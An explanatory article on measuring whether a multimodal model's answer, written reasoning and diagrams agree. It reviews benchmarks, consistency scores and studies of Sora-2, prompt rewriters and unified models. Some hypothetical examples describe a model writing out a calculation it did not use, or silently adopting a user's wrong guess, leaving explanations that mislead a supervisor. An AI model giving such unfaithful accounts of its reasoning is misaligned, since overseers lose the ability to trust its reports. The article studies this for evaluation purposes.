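# Measuring whether a multimodal model's answer, reasoning and diagrams agree

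## What has to agree: the answer, the written reasoning and the diagram

A multimodal model is an AI system that handles more than one kind of data, usually text and images. The older type, the vision-language model, takes in images and text and replies in text. A unified multimodal model both interprets and generates images, either as one network or as several models behind one interface. When a student asks such a system to explain a problem, the reply can contain an answer, written reasoning and a diagram. Different parts of the system may produce these, and the design doesn't guarantee that they agree. Researchers have begun to measure how often they agree.

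A school geometry problem shows what has to match. A model is asked for the length of the hypotenuse, the longest side, of a right triangle whose other sides are 6 cm and 8 cm. The final answer, the result the model commits to, should be 10 cm. The written reasoning, often called a chain of thought, should run roughly like this: by Pythagoras' theorem, the square of the hypotenuse is 36 + 64 = 100, so its length is 10. The rendered diagram should show a triangle with a small square marking the right angle where the sides labelled 6 and 8 meet, and the third side labelled 10.

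Now suppose the model puts that small square in the corner between the 6 and the 10. The answer and the calculation are still right, but the diagram shows an impossible triangle. The hypotenuse, which is the side opposite the right angle, must be the longest side, but here it is 8 cm long and another side is 10 cm.

### How a model produces a diagram

The method of drawing decides which mistakes are possible and how easily someone can catch them.

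The most familiar method is to generate pixels. An image generator takes a written prompt, sometimes with a reference picture, and returns a grid of coloured dots. Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* is a current family of these generators, and OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people make 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. Some generators start from noise and clean it up in steps (diffusion), while others produce the picture piece by piece, much as a language model produces words. Either way, the finished file holds only colours, so a person or another model has to look at the picture to tell which corner has the right angle.

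It also matters which model does the drawing. *UniG2U-Bench* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of system. End-to-end models use one jointly trained network to draw and answer, decoupled systems combine separately trained modules, and agentic systems have a text model that calls an outside image generator as a tool. In an agentic system, the text model writes a drawing request and then looks at the image the generator returns. A misplaced right angle could come from a vague request or from a bad rendering of a good one. Because the words and the picture come from different models, it would be a stretch to read a conflict between them as one model contradicting itself.

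A model can instead write code, which ordinary software then renders. A few lines place the corners of the triangle at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 8). The right angle at the origin and the third side's length of 10 are then exact, even if the model is poor at drawing freehand. The model can still get a coordinate wrong or put a label on the wrong side, but a person can read the coordinates and a program can check them. However, code works far better for triangles, graphs and circuits than for a cluttered room.

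If the question comes with a picture, the model can also crop or edit it. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, studied two models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, that call a zoom tool during their reasoning. The model specifies a rectangle, and the tool returns that part of the image. Every pixel of a crop comes from the original, so a crop can't misrepresent the scene, but Liu and colleagues found crops that showed something irrelevant or cut off what was needed to answer the question.

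Editing with a generator is riskier, because the generator draws new content into the scene. In *Reasoning with Image Generation*, Singhi, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) built ReImagin, an agent that writes short Python programs that can crop, overlay or subtract images and can also call an image generator. For a jigsaw-like puzzle, it has the generator remove the white space, then subtracts one image from another to isolate the missing piece. Some of the edits introduce errors that cropping can't. When the agent called the generator to draw a line through a motorcycle in the direction the motorcycle faced, the generator drew one at right angles to that direction.

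In a video, a diagram has to stay correct over time. Google DeepMind also offers Veo, which generates video with sound, and the image model that OpenAI released in November 2026 can make short animated GIFs. An animated proof of Pythagoras' theorem that slides pieces of one square into another has to keep every area constant from frame to frame, so one correct frame is weak evidence that the whole animation is correct. Similarly, an interactive figure has to be correct for every value the user can set. OpenAI's *New ways to learn math and science in ChatGPT* (2026) introduced modules on more than 70 topics, including Pythagoras' theorem, in which the user changes a variable and watches the figure respond.

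### Agreement, correctness and faithfulness

Two outputs agree if they contain the same information about the problem, whether or not it is true. An output is correct if it matches the true solution. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually led the model to its answer. A reader can check agreement by comparing the outputs with each other, and correctness by comparing an output with the solution. Faithfulness concerns the process inside the model, so neither comparison can test it. The usual test is to change part of the explanation and see whether the answer changes.

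Agreement between the outputs, correctness, and disclosure of what produced the answer are separate properties, and each can hold without the other two. Suppose a user asks for the hypotenuse of a right triangle and mentions a friend's guess of 14 cm. The model adopts the guess, writes that the hypotenuse is the sum of the short sides, and draws a triangle with the long side labelled 14 cm. The answer, reasoning and diagram agree, but all three are wrong and none mentions the guess that produced the answer.

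A model's answer can be correct even when its diagram conflicts with its text and its written calculation didn't produce the answer. Suppose the 6-8-10 triangle appeared so often in training that the model simply recalls the 10. It writes out a calculation it didn't use and draws the right angle in the wrong corner.

Faithfulness can hold alone if the model actually adds the short sides, reports doing so, and answers 14, while a separate image generator labels the long side 12. The written reasoning accurately describes a bad method, but the diagram matches neither the text nor the correct length.

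Correctness and agreement are not completely independent. The hypotenuse has only one correct length, so if the answer and the diagram both give the correct length, they agree. When they give different lengths, at most one of them is correct.

Papers use these words differently, which can mislead anyone who compares scores across them. Singhi and colleagues label an image "faithful" if it carries out the transformation that the agent requested, which is a kind of correctness. Liu and colleagues define faithfulness much as above, but also require that the words alone, and the pictures alone, contain enough information to reach the correct answer. This makes correctness part of the definition, so a model that misdraws the triangle and reads its wrong answer off the drawing would fail, even though the drawing did produce the answer.

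A diagram can also leave something out. If no number stands beside the hypotenuse, the picture neither agrees nor disagrees with "10 cm". Whoever builds a measure has to decide how to count such omissions, and that decision can affect the score more than anything else. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Wang, Zekas and colleagues (2026) had unified models draw scenes from detailed descriptions, then scored the relations between objects, such as who sits on what. When they counted every relation in the description, their eight open-source models scored between 0.04 and 0.67 out of 1. When they counted only relations between objects they could match to the description, all eight scored above 0.84. Most of the failure came from missing or unrecognisable objects, and little of it from objects in the wrong relation.

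### Three pairs and eight combinations

The answer, the written reasoning and the diagram form three pairs to compare. The answer and the reasoning are the easiest pair because both are text. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) compared them using Qwen3-32B as a judge, meaning a model that grades another model's output. The paper gave the judge the question, the reasoning and the final answer letter, with instructions to ignore whether the letter was correct. If the reasoning ends with B as the answer but the model then answers C, the pair is inconsistent, even if C is correct.

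The reasoning and the diagram share the most content, including which corner has the right angle, which side carries which label and which side is longest. Wen and colleagues use GPT-4o to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a generated picture follows its plan. *Bridging Modal Isolation in Interleaved Thinking* (2026), which concerns models that alternate written steps with auxiliary drawings, instead tests whether each new drawing is correct. Its judge compares the drawing with a correct one and returns a yes or no on whether the two are logically equivalent. A drawing that follows a mistaken plan exactly would score well on plan-following but fail this comparison.

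A hurried reader notices whether the answer and the diagram agree, though the two may share only one fact. Wen and colleagues score this pair too, but in the same score they give credit for whether the answer fits the question and whether the reasoning is coherent. On chart and table questions, pictures from the 2025 model ILLUME+ scored 1.01 for carrying out the plan, almost the lowest possible mark, but 4.41 for consistency with the final answer. A picture that fails its plan so badly can't contain much for an answer to agree with, so the high mark probably comes from the other two criteria.

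If two of the three pairs agree, a researcher can't infer that the third does too, unless all the checks concern the same fact. In a geometry problem, the reasoning and the diagram may agree on where the right angle is, and the answer and the reasoning may agree on a length, while the diagram shows a different length.

If a grader marks each output right or wrong, there are eight possible results. For the triangle they might look like this:

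| Final answer | Written reasoning | Diagram | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 10 cm, from 36 + 64 = 100, with a correct triangle |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The same text, with the right angle in the wrong corner |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 10 cm, "because the hypotenuse is always 2 more than the longer side", with a correct triangle |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The same false rule, with the right angle in the wrong corner |
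| Wrong | Right | Right | The calculation reaches 10, the last line gives 12 cm, the triangle is correct |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The same slip, with the right angle in the wrong corner |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 14 cm, from adding the short sides, beside a correct triangle |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 14 cm, from adding the short sides, with 14 beside the long side |

Two mixed cases matter most. In the text-right, picture-wrong case, the answer or the reasoning is correct but the diagram is wrong. A test that grades only final answers will pass every such reply whose answer is right. In the picture-right, text-wrong case, the diagram is correct but the answer or the reasoning is wrong, so the system had the information it needed in the diagram and failed to use it.

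Singhi and colleagues describe cases where the picture was correct but the answer was wrong. One question asked for the size of the object that a large sedan would hit if it moved backward. The generated picture showed the sedan's path correctly, but the model named a small purple bus when the right answer was "large". In another case, the generator drew the missing puzzle piece correctly, but the model matched it to option C instead of D.

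A model's text can also give a right answer with a wrong reason. In *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026), which tests how models compare images, a model sometimes correctly detects a difference but invents the explanation, for example by describing a change of colour as a change of position.

### A hundred problems

Studies often grade the text by its final answer alone, which reduces the eight combinations to four. Take 100 invented problems on which a model both answers and draws:

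| | Picture right | Picture wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text right | 60 | 25 | 85 |
| Text wrong | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

In 6 of the 10 problems where the text and the diagram are both wrong, they share the same error, such as a hypotenuse of 14. In the other 4, their errors differ.

Text accuracy is 60 + 25, or 85%, and picture accuracy is 60 + 5, or 65%. These figures are relevant when a product will show only one of the two outputs. They don't measure how often both are correct on the same item.

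The words and the picture agree in content on 66% of problems (60 where both are right and 6 where both make the same error). Checking for agreement can flag errors when no answer key exists, because at least one output must be wrong in each of the 34 problems where they conflict. A reader who rechecked all 34 would catch 9 of the 15 wrong answers (5 beside correct pictures and 4 beside pictures with different errors). In the other 25, the reader would find a correct answer beside a wrong picture. When the outputs match, the answer is right in 60 of 66 cases, or 91%, a modest gain over the 85% for all problems.

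Of the 85 correct answers, 25 (about 29%) come with a wrong diagram. This is the relevant figure for a teacher who has already checked the answer and is deciding whether to put the diagram on the board. The same 25 cases are 25% of all 100 problems, and papers don't always make clear which of the two percentages they report.

Cohen's kappa measures whether the text and the picture tend to be right on the same problems more often than chance would produce. They are right together or wrong together on 60 + 10 = 70 problems, a rate of 0.70. If success in one had nothing to do with success in the other, the expected rate would be

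0.85 × 0.65 + 0.15 × 0.35 = 0.605.

Kappa is the excess over chance divided by the largest excess possible:

(0.70 − 0.605) / (1 − 0.605) ≈ 0.24.

A kappa of 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.24 is weak. Kappa couldn't reach 1 here however much the errors overlapped, because the accuracies differ (85% and 65%). It also doesn't measure whether the content agrees. Agreement in content would be 70% if all 10 problems where both are wrong shared an error and 60% if none did, but kappa would be 0.24 in either case.

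That distinction matters for a measure published by Wang, Zekas and colleagues, who ask a model to draw a scene and, separately, to answer questions about a picture of the same scene. They grade each fact in the drawing and each answer against a reference on a scale from 0 to 1, and define agreement as the average of 1 minus the gap between the two grades. With plain right-or-wrong grades, the invented table would score 0.70. The formula counts two different errors as full agreement because both earn 0. A second version multiplies each term by the average of the two grades, so that shared failure earns nothing, and the table would score 0.60. Neither score matches the 66% agreement that a reader comparing both outputs would see. The second version can lower scores drastically, as with MMaDA-8B, a 2025 model that falls from 0.630 to 0.144. Wang, Zekas and colleagues describe this model as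 consistently hallucinating, but the grades support only the weaker claim that it is often wrong both when drawing and when answering, since neither version distinguishes matching errors from different ones.

Real data allow the same arithmetic. Singhi and colleagues checked 120 of ReImagin's generated images by hand and judged 75% of them correct. The agent answered correctly in 87% of the cases with a correct image and in 43% of the cases with a wrong one. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, posed each question twice, once for an answer in text and once for an answer as an image. On their reasoning questions the system they list as GPT-Image-1, OpenAI's image model of 2025, was right in text 73% of the time, right in images 56%, and right in both 51%. The four cells follow by subtraction and multiplication:

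| Per 100 problems | Both right | Only text right | Only picture right | Both wrong | Correct answers with a wrong picture | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented table | 60 | 25 | 5 | 10 | 29% | 0.24 |
| Singhi and colleagues, ReImagin | 65 | 11 | 10 | 14 | 14% | 0.45 |
| Wang, Chen and colleagues, GPT-Image-1 | 51 | 22 | 5 | 22 | 30% | 0.43 |

GPT-Image-1 and the invented model give correct answers without a correct picture at nearly the same rate, but GPT-Image-1 has a much higher kappa because it gets both the answer and the picture wrong on many more problems. Reporting only kappa would make GPT-Image-1 look more coherent, even though a teacher choosing diagrams would notice no difference between the two.

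The ReImagin row rests on few images, since the 11 represents only about 13 of the 120. It also shows a link between good pictures and good answers, which could arise because better pictures help the model answer or because, as Singhi and colleagues point out, a scene that is hard to draw may also be hard to reason about. They have some evidence that the picture itself matters. When the system drew ten candidates and a model picked the best, accuracy on spatial questions with Gemini-3.1-Pro rose from 53.3% to 59.0%.

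### What a mismatch means for the reader

Disagreement does the most harm to the many people who can't work out the answer for themselves. OpenAI reports that 140 million people a week use ChatGPT to understand mathematics and science. Anthropic's *Claude adesso può creare tabelle interattive, diagrammi e visualizzazioni* (2026) describes a feature, on by default, that lets its model Claude build diagrams inside its replies to aid understanding. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils Image Model That's Better at Charts and Diagrams* (2026), OpenAI says its April 2026 image model lets users create accurate, complex scientific diagrams. A learner who sees a correct 10 beside a misplaced right angle can't tell which to trust, and may well remember the picture. But for someone who reads a model's explanation in order to supervise it, a visible conflict is useful because it exposes an error.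 The danger for a supervisor is an explanation whose parts agree but had no role in producing the answer, because the supervisor can check every line without learning why the model acted as it did.

*Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) first paired written justifications with visual ones, at a time when researchers were already asking whether explanations help people catch errors. Its system answered a question about a photograph, wrote a sentence justifying the answer, and highlighted the region that held the evidence. Given the question "Is this a healthy meal?", it could answer no, mention the hot dog, and highlight it.

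They then tested whether people could tell from the explanation when the system was wrong. Participants saw the image, the question, the correct answer and the explanation, but not the system's own answer, and guessed whether that answer was right. The system was right half the time. Without an explanation, people guessed correctly in 57.5% of cases on general questions about images and 51.5% on naming an activity, close to chance. With both the sentence and the highlighted region, they guessed correctly in 70.0% and 80.5% of cases.

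Agreement between the answer and the explanation probably accounts for much of this result. Park and colleagues show examples in which the explanation fits the wrong answer. In one, the system mistakes an activity for vacuuming, justifies that answer in words, and highlights an object that looks like a vacuum cleaner. Anyone who knows the right answer can spot the mistake from such an explanation, whereas a correct explanation attached to the same wrong answer would have hidden it.

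It is harder to say how much the highlighting contributed. A version of the system without it scored 61.5% and 76.5%, but that version also wrote worse sentences, so the gap reflects both differences. A highlight on a photograph can be wrong only by marking the wrong place, whereas a drawn diagram can add a false fact to the scene.

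## Asking the same question in words and in pictures

One way to compare a system's words with its pictures is to have it answer each problem once in text and once as a picture, then grade each answer separately against the key. Graders don't have to judge whether a diagram matches a paragraph. If the system scores higher in one medium, it must have answered at least one problem correctly in that medium and incorrectly in the other.

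### Sora-2's spoken and drawn answers

In *Thinking with Video*, Tong, Mou and colleagues (2025) tested Sora-2, an OpenAI video generator that also produces sound. They gave the model each maths problem as both text and an image, and asked for a ten-second video that worked out the solution on a whiteboard, with a soundtrack that stated only the final answer. A speech recogniser transcribed the audio, and GPT-4o checked the transcript against the correct answer. In a separate pass, GPT-4o checked the answer shown in the last frame of the video.

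On 185 problems from GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, the spoken answer was right 98.9% of the time and the last frame 75.7%. On 100 competition problems from MATH-500, the figures were 92.0% and 67.0%. The gap was widest on MMMU, a set of university-level questions that include images, where the spoken answer was right 69.2% of the time and the last frame 38.3%.

The pictures in these tests are mostly writing. A last frame passes if the right number or letter appears on it, even if a sketch beside it has a misplaced right angle. The scores therefore measure only whether the final answer is right in both words and pictures, and a diagram can be wrong in many other ways.

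Memorised answers don't explain the gap. Tong and colleagues had a language model rewrite the GSM8K problems with new numbers, and Sora-2 scored 100.0% on spoken answers and 78.4% on answers shown on screen. But the size of the gap is less certain than its direction, because the frames were graded more strictly than the transcripts. GPT-4o graded both, with instructions to be lenient about phrasing in the transcripts but to reject any frame with conflicting marked answers. When people checked 173 of the grades, GPT-4o was right on 97.7% of the transcripts and 89.6% of the frames. Even if the error rate for frames is the same on GSM8K and every error rejected a correct frame, correcting the grades would close less than half of the 23-point gap.

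Unusable final frames also inflate the error count for picture answers. Some Sora-2 videos end in colour bars or a black screen, so a solution that was correct and legible two seconds earlier can score zero.

The effect of those frames shows up in Arc Connect, a puzzle on which Sora-2 does better in pictures than in speech. A band hides the middle of a curve. One end sticks out on the left, and five labelled arcs stick out on the right, only one of which continues the curve. Sora-2 had to remove the band and say the letter of the matching arc. A program then checked which arc on the right joined the one on the left.

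The spoken letter was right on 12% of the 50 puzzles, which is hard to tell from the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The last frame was right on 56%. Having the program examine every fifth frame and take the most common result raised the picture score to 68%. Voting across five videos per puzzle raised it to 90%, while the spoken score stayed at 12%. So Sora-2 could usually complete the curve, but its spoken answers gave almost no information about the result.

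Arc Connect is an extreme case. Across all 21 kinds of geometric puzzle in the study, the spoken answers were right 28.0% of the time, and the answers shown in the majority of frames were right 40.2% of the time. On some puzzles, the spoken answers were more accurate. When asked for the centre of the circle that fits inside a triangle, Sora-2 named the right point aloud 48% of the time and marked it 34% of the time.

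### What two averages reveal about disagreement

Tong and colleagues report accuracy for each medium but not how often both answers to the same problem were right. The two accuracies still put limits on the disagreement. Let *a* be the text accuracy (here, the accuracy of the spoken answers), *v* the picture accuracy, and *b* the unknown share of problems on which both are right. The share of problems on which the text answer is right and the picture answer is wrong is then *a* − *b*.

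The overlap *b* can't exceed either accuracy, so it is at most min(*a*, *v*). It also can't be too small. If *a* and *v* add up to more than 1, the two sets of right answers must overlap by at least *a* + *v* − 1. Putting the largest and smallest possible *b* into *a* − *b* gives

max(0, *a* − *v*) ≤ text-right, picture-wrong ≤ min(*a*, 1 − *v*).

Swapping *a* and *v* gives the limits for the reverse case. Applied to Sora-2, in percent:

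| Test | Spoken | Picture | Spoken right, picture wrong | Picture right, spoken wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 98.9 | 75.7 | 23.2 to 24.3 | 0 to 1.1 |
| MATH-500 | 92.0 | 67.0 | 25.0 to 33.0 | 0 to 8.0 |
| MMMU | 69.2 | 38.3 | 30.9 to 61.7 | 0 to 30.8 |
| MMLU | 67.3 | 69.1 | 0 to 30.9 | 1.8 to 32.7 |
| Arc Connect (majority of frames) | 12 | 68 | 0 to 12 | 56 to 68 |

On GSM8K, Sora-2 answered 183 of the 185 problems correctly aloud and 140 correctly on screen, so it gave a correct spoken answer but a wrong picture on 43 to 45 of them. That range is so narrow that the missing data hardly matter. On Arc Connect, at least 28 of the 50 puzzles have a correct picture and a wrong spoken letter.

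The result on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, is worrying because similar accuracies don't show that Sora-2's spoken answers match the ones written in its pictures. The two accuracies differ by about one question on a sample of 57, and the answers may well agree. But the same averages would result if Sora-2 gave a right spoken answer with a wrong picture on 30.9% of the questions and did the reverse on 32.7%, so the two could conflict on nearly two thirds of the test.

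The gap between the lower and upper limits always equals the smallest of *a*, *v*, 1 − *a* and 1 − *v*. Separate accuracies therefore give a narrow range for the disagreement when the system is almost always right or almost always wrong in one medium, and a wide range when both accuracies are in the middle range. Computing Cohen's kappa also requires the joint count.

Wang, Chen and colleagues do report the joint count for their benchmark, giving how often each system was right in text, right in images, and right in both. On their world-knowledge questions, the open model Emu3.5 scored 60.1% in text and 58.3% in images, but it was right in both on only 47.7%. By subtraction, it was right only in text on 12.4% of the questions and only in images on 10.7%, so its text and image answers conflicted on 23% of them even though the averages were nearly equal.

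The limits also provide an easy way to check published tables. For the model UniPic2, the same study lists 3.93% of reasoning questions as answered correctly in images and 7.86% as answered correctly in both media. The second figure can't be larger than the first, so at least one of them is wrong.

Like any comparison of grades, the limits miss conflicts between two different wrong answers.

### Bad reasoning or bad drawing?

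A wrong picture can come from a wrong solution or from a bad rendering of a right one. On GSM8K, Sora-2 spoke the right answer to almost every problem but failed to show it on screen in about a quarter of them, so most of its wrong pictures were almost certainly bad renderings. It is unclear which part of the system had the right answer.

Many video services pass the user's request through a language model, called a prompt rewriter, before the video generator receives it. Outsiders can't control any rewriter inside Sora-2, so Tong and colleagues ran the test on Alibaba's Wan 2.5, which lets users turn its rewriter on or off. With the rewriter on, Wan 2.5 scored 78.4% on GSM8K for answers shown on screen and 31.9% for answers spoken aloud. With it off, both scores were zero. On MMLU, the scores fell from 74.1% on screen and 50.0% aloud to zero for both. On MMMU, they fell from 47.0% to 2.0%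 on screen and from 14.0% to zero aloud.

In one example, the problem says that a park has 6 girls and twice as many boys, and asks for the number of children. A language model rewrote the request for the video generator, and the rewritten version already contained the number of boys (12), the total (18), and an instruction for the voice to state 18. So the language model solved the problem, and the video generator copied out the solution in both writing and speech. Without the rewriter, the video showed a garbled copy of the question and no answer.

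If Sora-2 works in the same way, as Tong and colleagues suspect, the gap between its spoken and written answers measures how much better it copies in one medium than in the other. The better medium would then depend on the generator, and it does. Wan 2.5 copied better in writing than in speech. On a smaller set of questions, Google's Veo 3.1 did better in speech on GSM8K (93.3%, against 80.0% in writing) but far better in writing on MMMU (45%, against 10% in speech).

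Chu, Shi and colleagues ran a similar test in November 2026, with current systems and tighter controls (*Pixel is All You Need*). They print a question on a card with an empty answer box and ask the generator to complete the card. The tasks range from copying a string of characters, through applying a rule to a word, to arithmetic and factual questions. A judge model transcribes the box's contents without access to the question or the answer key, and an item counts only if the transcription matches the answer exactly. This avoids a weakness of the Sora-2 grading, where the judge was given the right answer before it was shown the frame.

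In the default condition, the generator received the card and a fixed instruction. In the rewrite condition, a language model first expanded the instruction, often working out the answer along the way. In the delete condition, the generator received the same expanded instruction with every trace of the answer removed. The accuracies, in percent:

| System | Default | Rewrite | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
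| Qwen-Image-2.1 (images) | 0.0 | 86.0 | 0.0 |
| FLUX.3-klein (images) | 0.0 | 83.4 | 0.0 |
| MiniMax-H3 (video) | 1.4 | 98.3 | 0.0 |
| Wan 3.0 (video) | 0.0 | 83.3 | no result |
| GPT-Image-2.5 (images) | no result | 98.0 | no result |

Wan 3.0 gives the clearest comparison because only the rewriter switch changed, while the card, the instruction and the random seed stayed the same. GPT-Image-2.5 always runs its language model, so Chu and colleagues couldn't test its generator alone. But it scored 98.0%, so the best closed systems of late 2026 can write a short correct answer into a picture, which Sora-2 often failed to do a year earlier.

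The zeros in the default column are weak evidence that the image editors reason poorly, because the editors also scored zero on copying a string printed on the same card, which takes no reasoning. They may not have treated the card as a task.

Chu and colleagues addressed this by training four image editors to fill in the box. After training, the editors copied new strings correctly 80% to 93% of the time, so they had learned what the box was for. But they answered at most 2% of arithmetic and factual questions correctly, even when the questions came from the training set. Their text encoders, the language models that process the instruction for the generator, correctly answered at least 83% of the arithmetic questions and 86% of the factual ones when used as chatbots.

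Chu and colleagues decoded the signal that Qwen-Image-2.1's text encoder passes to its image generator. For 140 of 150 factual questions, the first piece of the right answer was among the ten most likely continuations, but the generator wrote none of those answers in the image.

For unified multimodal models, Chu and colleagues added a render condition, in which the prompt states the answer and the model only has to write it in an image. SenseNova passed on 99.7% of items, Emu3.5 on 27.0%, BAGEL on 13.3% and InternVL-U on 1.3%. Because BAGEL usually can't write an answer even when it is given one, a wrong picture from it is almost no evidence of bad reasoning. Its text module answered 83% of a sample of 450 items correctly in words.

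SenseNova puts its answers into pictures reliably enough that its wrong pictures mostly reflect wrong reasoning. When it reasoned in text before drawing, its reasoning contained the right answer on 290 of 300 items, and the picture was right on 287 of those. The picture was right on only one of the other 10. SenseNova's pictures were therefore about as accurate as the reasoning before them. InternVL-U was weak at both reasoning and drawing. Its reasoning contained the right answer on only 148 of 300 items, and its picture was right on only 36 of those.

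Models can learn to solve some problems by working only in pictures. Chu and colleagues also trained small models from scratch that take in and produce only pixels, with no text component. One with 130 million parameters solved 78.6% of simple word problems when it wrote its working frame by frame, against 1.2% when it had to produce the answer in a single image. Such a model carries only the canvas from one frame to the next, so any intermediate result it uses later has to be in the picture. This makes its frames much closer to a faithful explanation than a video in which the generator copies out a language model's solution, though so far these models handle only narrow, artificial tasks.

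### Grading the writing, the steps and the answer separately

A hand audit of 115 Sora-2 solutions found that a correct final answer can follow garbled working. Hong and Zhou (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation*, tried to separate the faults by grading in layers.

They first asked image generators to copy passages from Wikipedia of 64 to 512 words, and dropped two models that couldn't write legibly. The remaining models had to produce whole solutions as images, for 500 competition maths problems, 300 questions about long passages and 400 school science questions. GPT-5.2 read each image and gave two scores. The answer score is the share of final answers that are right. For the step score, GPT-5.2 marked every written step as valid or not. Finally, GPT-4.1 estimated what share of the characters in each image were clearly readable. On the maths problems:

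| System | Answer score | Step score | Clearly readable characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, text only | 0.934 | 0.969 | – |
| GPT-Image-2 | 0.728 | 0.845 | – |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 0.761 | 0.419 | 99.6% |
| Qwen-Image | 0.678 | 0.507 | 96.7% |
| GPT-Image-1.5, medium quality | 0.520 | 0.615 | 99.9% |
| GPT-Image-1.5, low quality | 0.011 | 0.126 | 98.3% |

Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image, a 2025 model, got three quarters of the answers right, but fewer than half of its steps were valid. The gap was wider on the science questions, where it scored 0.981 for answers and 0.319 for steps. Nearly all the characters it rendered were readable, so Hong and Zhou conclude that poor rendering alone can't explain the invalid steps.

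That conclusion is probably right for some of the errors, but readability is the wrong test for it, because a readable character can still be the wrong one. In the copying task, 98.8% of Gemini's characters were readable, yet its character error rate was 0.506, or about one error for every two characters in the original, counting missing and extra text. Miscopying should be rarer in the steps of a maths solution, which are much shorter than a 512-word passage. Still, a system that solved the problem in hidden text and then miscopied its working would produce this same pattern of right answers, bad steps and clear letters. Hong and Zhou accept that a model may reason internally and fail to write that reasoning out. Giving the model a correct solution to copy, as in the render condition, would show how many of the bad steps come from copying.

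The two GPT-Image-1.5 rows support the same conclusion. On the same problems, changing the model's quality setting from low to medium raised its answer score from almost zero to 0.520. Someone who tested only the low setting might have concluded that the model couldn't do mathematics.

### Does a model know the same thing when it reads and when it draws?

A unified model that recognises a microwave oven in a photograph should also be able to draw one. If both abilities rely on the same knowledge, the model should succeed at both tasks or fail at both. Several groups have tried to score models on this consistency.

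Wang, Chen and colleagues compute a gap score from 0 to 100, using a statistical model from educational testing. In each medium, the chance of a right answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))),

where θ is the model's ability in that medium and β is the medium's difficulty. Let *D* be the difference between the fitted text ability and the fitted image ability. The starting gap is |*D*| / (1 + |*D*|). The method then lowers the gap when the media succeed together and raises it when they fail together. If *s* is the share of questions right in both media and *f* the share wrong in both, the final gap *G*, before scaling to 100, satisfies

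*G* / (1 − *G*) = |*D*| × e^(2(*f* − *s*)).

The gap score is not a rate of disagreement, because two models whose text and image grades conflict equally often can get very different scores. Suppose two models both have *D* = 1, and each has conflicting grades on 10% of questions. If the first fails in both media on 80% of questions and succeeds in both on 10%, it scores 80. If the second succeeds in both on 80% and fails in both on 10%, it scores 20. Emu3.5's results show the same problem. On world knowledge, its text and images conflict on 23% of questions, and its gap score is 14. On a counting task, it was right in text 3% of the time and never in images, so the two conflict on only 3% of questions, but its gap score is 93.

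The formula also has only one difficulty value for all text answers and one for all image answers, so it can't adjust for hard questions. Wang, Chen and colleagues give that adjustment as their reason for using this kind of model.

*Unison* (Liu, Shuai and colleagues, 2026) tests a model by asking it questions about a picture and then having it draw a new picture from the matching caption. A judge model answers the same questions about the drawing, and the two sets of answers should match. However, if the original picture shows five people and the model counts six and then draws six, the match counts as "spurious consistency" and scores zero.

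That rule is sensible for choosing a model to use, but it discards the best evidence about whether reading and drawing share the same knowledge, which is the mistakes they have in common. Two unrelated modules can easily both be right, because there is only one right answer, but they would seldom make the same odd mistake.

The rule also means that the combined score can't exceed the score for the weaker skill. Gemini 3 Pro scored 98.3 for reading, 88.1 for drawing and 86.9 for the two together, and GPT-5.2 scored 98.6, 86.3 and 84.7. Both combined scores are just below the drawing scores. Liu, Shuai and colleagues note that D-DiT reads worse than TokenFlow but has a higher combined score, 58.1 against 44.5, and suggest that its more unified design may be why. A simpler explanation is that D-DiT draws better, 65.0 against 47.1. Dividing the combined score by the drawing score gives 89% for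 D-DiT and 94% for TokenFlow, so if anything TokenFlow's correct drawings are more often accompanied by correct reading.

What these scores lack is a baseline for how consistent two unrelated models would be. Chung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Are Any-to-Any Models More Consistent Across Modality Transfers Than Specialists?*, supply one. They compare four unified models with pairs assembled from different models, in which one model draws and another describes. Their tests use 1,000 images with captions, editing instructions and yes-or-no questions, and they define three kinds of consistency:

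- Cyclic consistency: drawing a caption and then describing the drawing should give back the content of the caption. The same should hold when the cycle starts from an image.
- Forward equivariance: changing "a red car" to "a blue car" in the caption and then drawing it should give the same result as drawing the red car and then recolouring it.
- Conjugated equivariance: drawing the caption, recolouring the drawing and describing the result should give the edited caption.

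On the first test, Seed-X preserved 61.5% of the answers from text to image and back, the most of any unified model that completed the cycle. The image generator Flux followed by the separate model Qwen2VL preserved 66.9%. That comparison mixes consistency with skill, since Flux may just draw better. A fairer comparison fixes the first model and varies its partner. Across both directions, the four unified models were their own best partner in five of eight cases, but never by more than 1.4 percentage points. On the third test, most of them worked reliably with themselves, though other partners often did better. So having reading and drawing in one network gave these models, all released by 2024, at most a slight advantage.

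Wang, Chen and colleagues tested shared knowledge more directly by training a model's ability to read or draw pictures and checking whether the other ability changed. They taught three unified models false swaps, for instance that a picture of a microwave oven shows a rice cooker. Training BAGEL and OmniGen2 on reading produced reading scores of 0.62 and 0.56 and left their drawings almost unchanged. Training Show-o on drawing produced a drawing score of 0.89 and hardly affected its reading. When the researchers taught the models about unfamiliar objects instead, a little of the new knowledge transferred to the other ability. The BAGEL result is less clean than the other two because training it on one ability alone destroyed the other, so the researchers had to mix in ordinary training data for both.

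## Rating explanations that mix text and diagrams

Marking words and pictures against an answer key works only if both contain an answer, and most diagrams in school explanations don't. A drawing of a pulley may help a student see which way the rope pulls, but it has no result to mark. So researchers give a judge model the explanation and a rubric that lists the criteria and describes what earns each mark. The judge returns a mark for every criterion, often from 1 to 5, and the researchers average the marks over many problems.

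The meaning of those averages depends heavily on what the judge is given. A judge given only the text can't detect a conflict with the diagram. The wording of the rubric also matters, and several scores called "alignment" include correctness.
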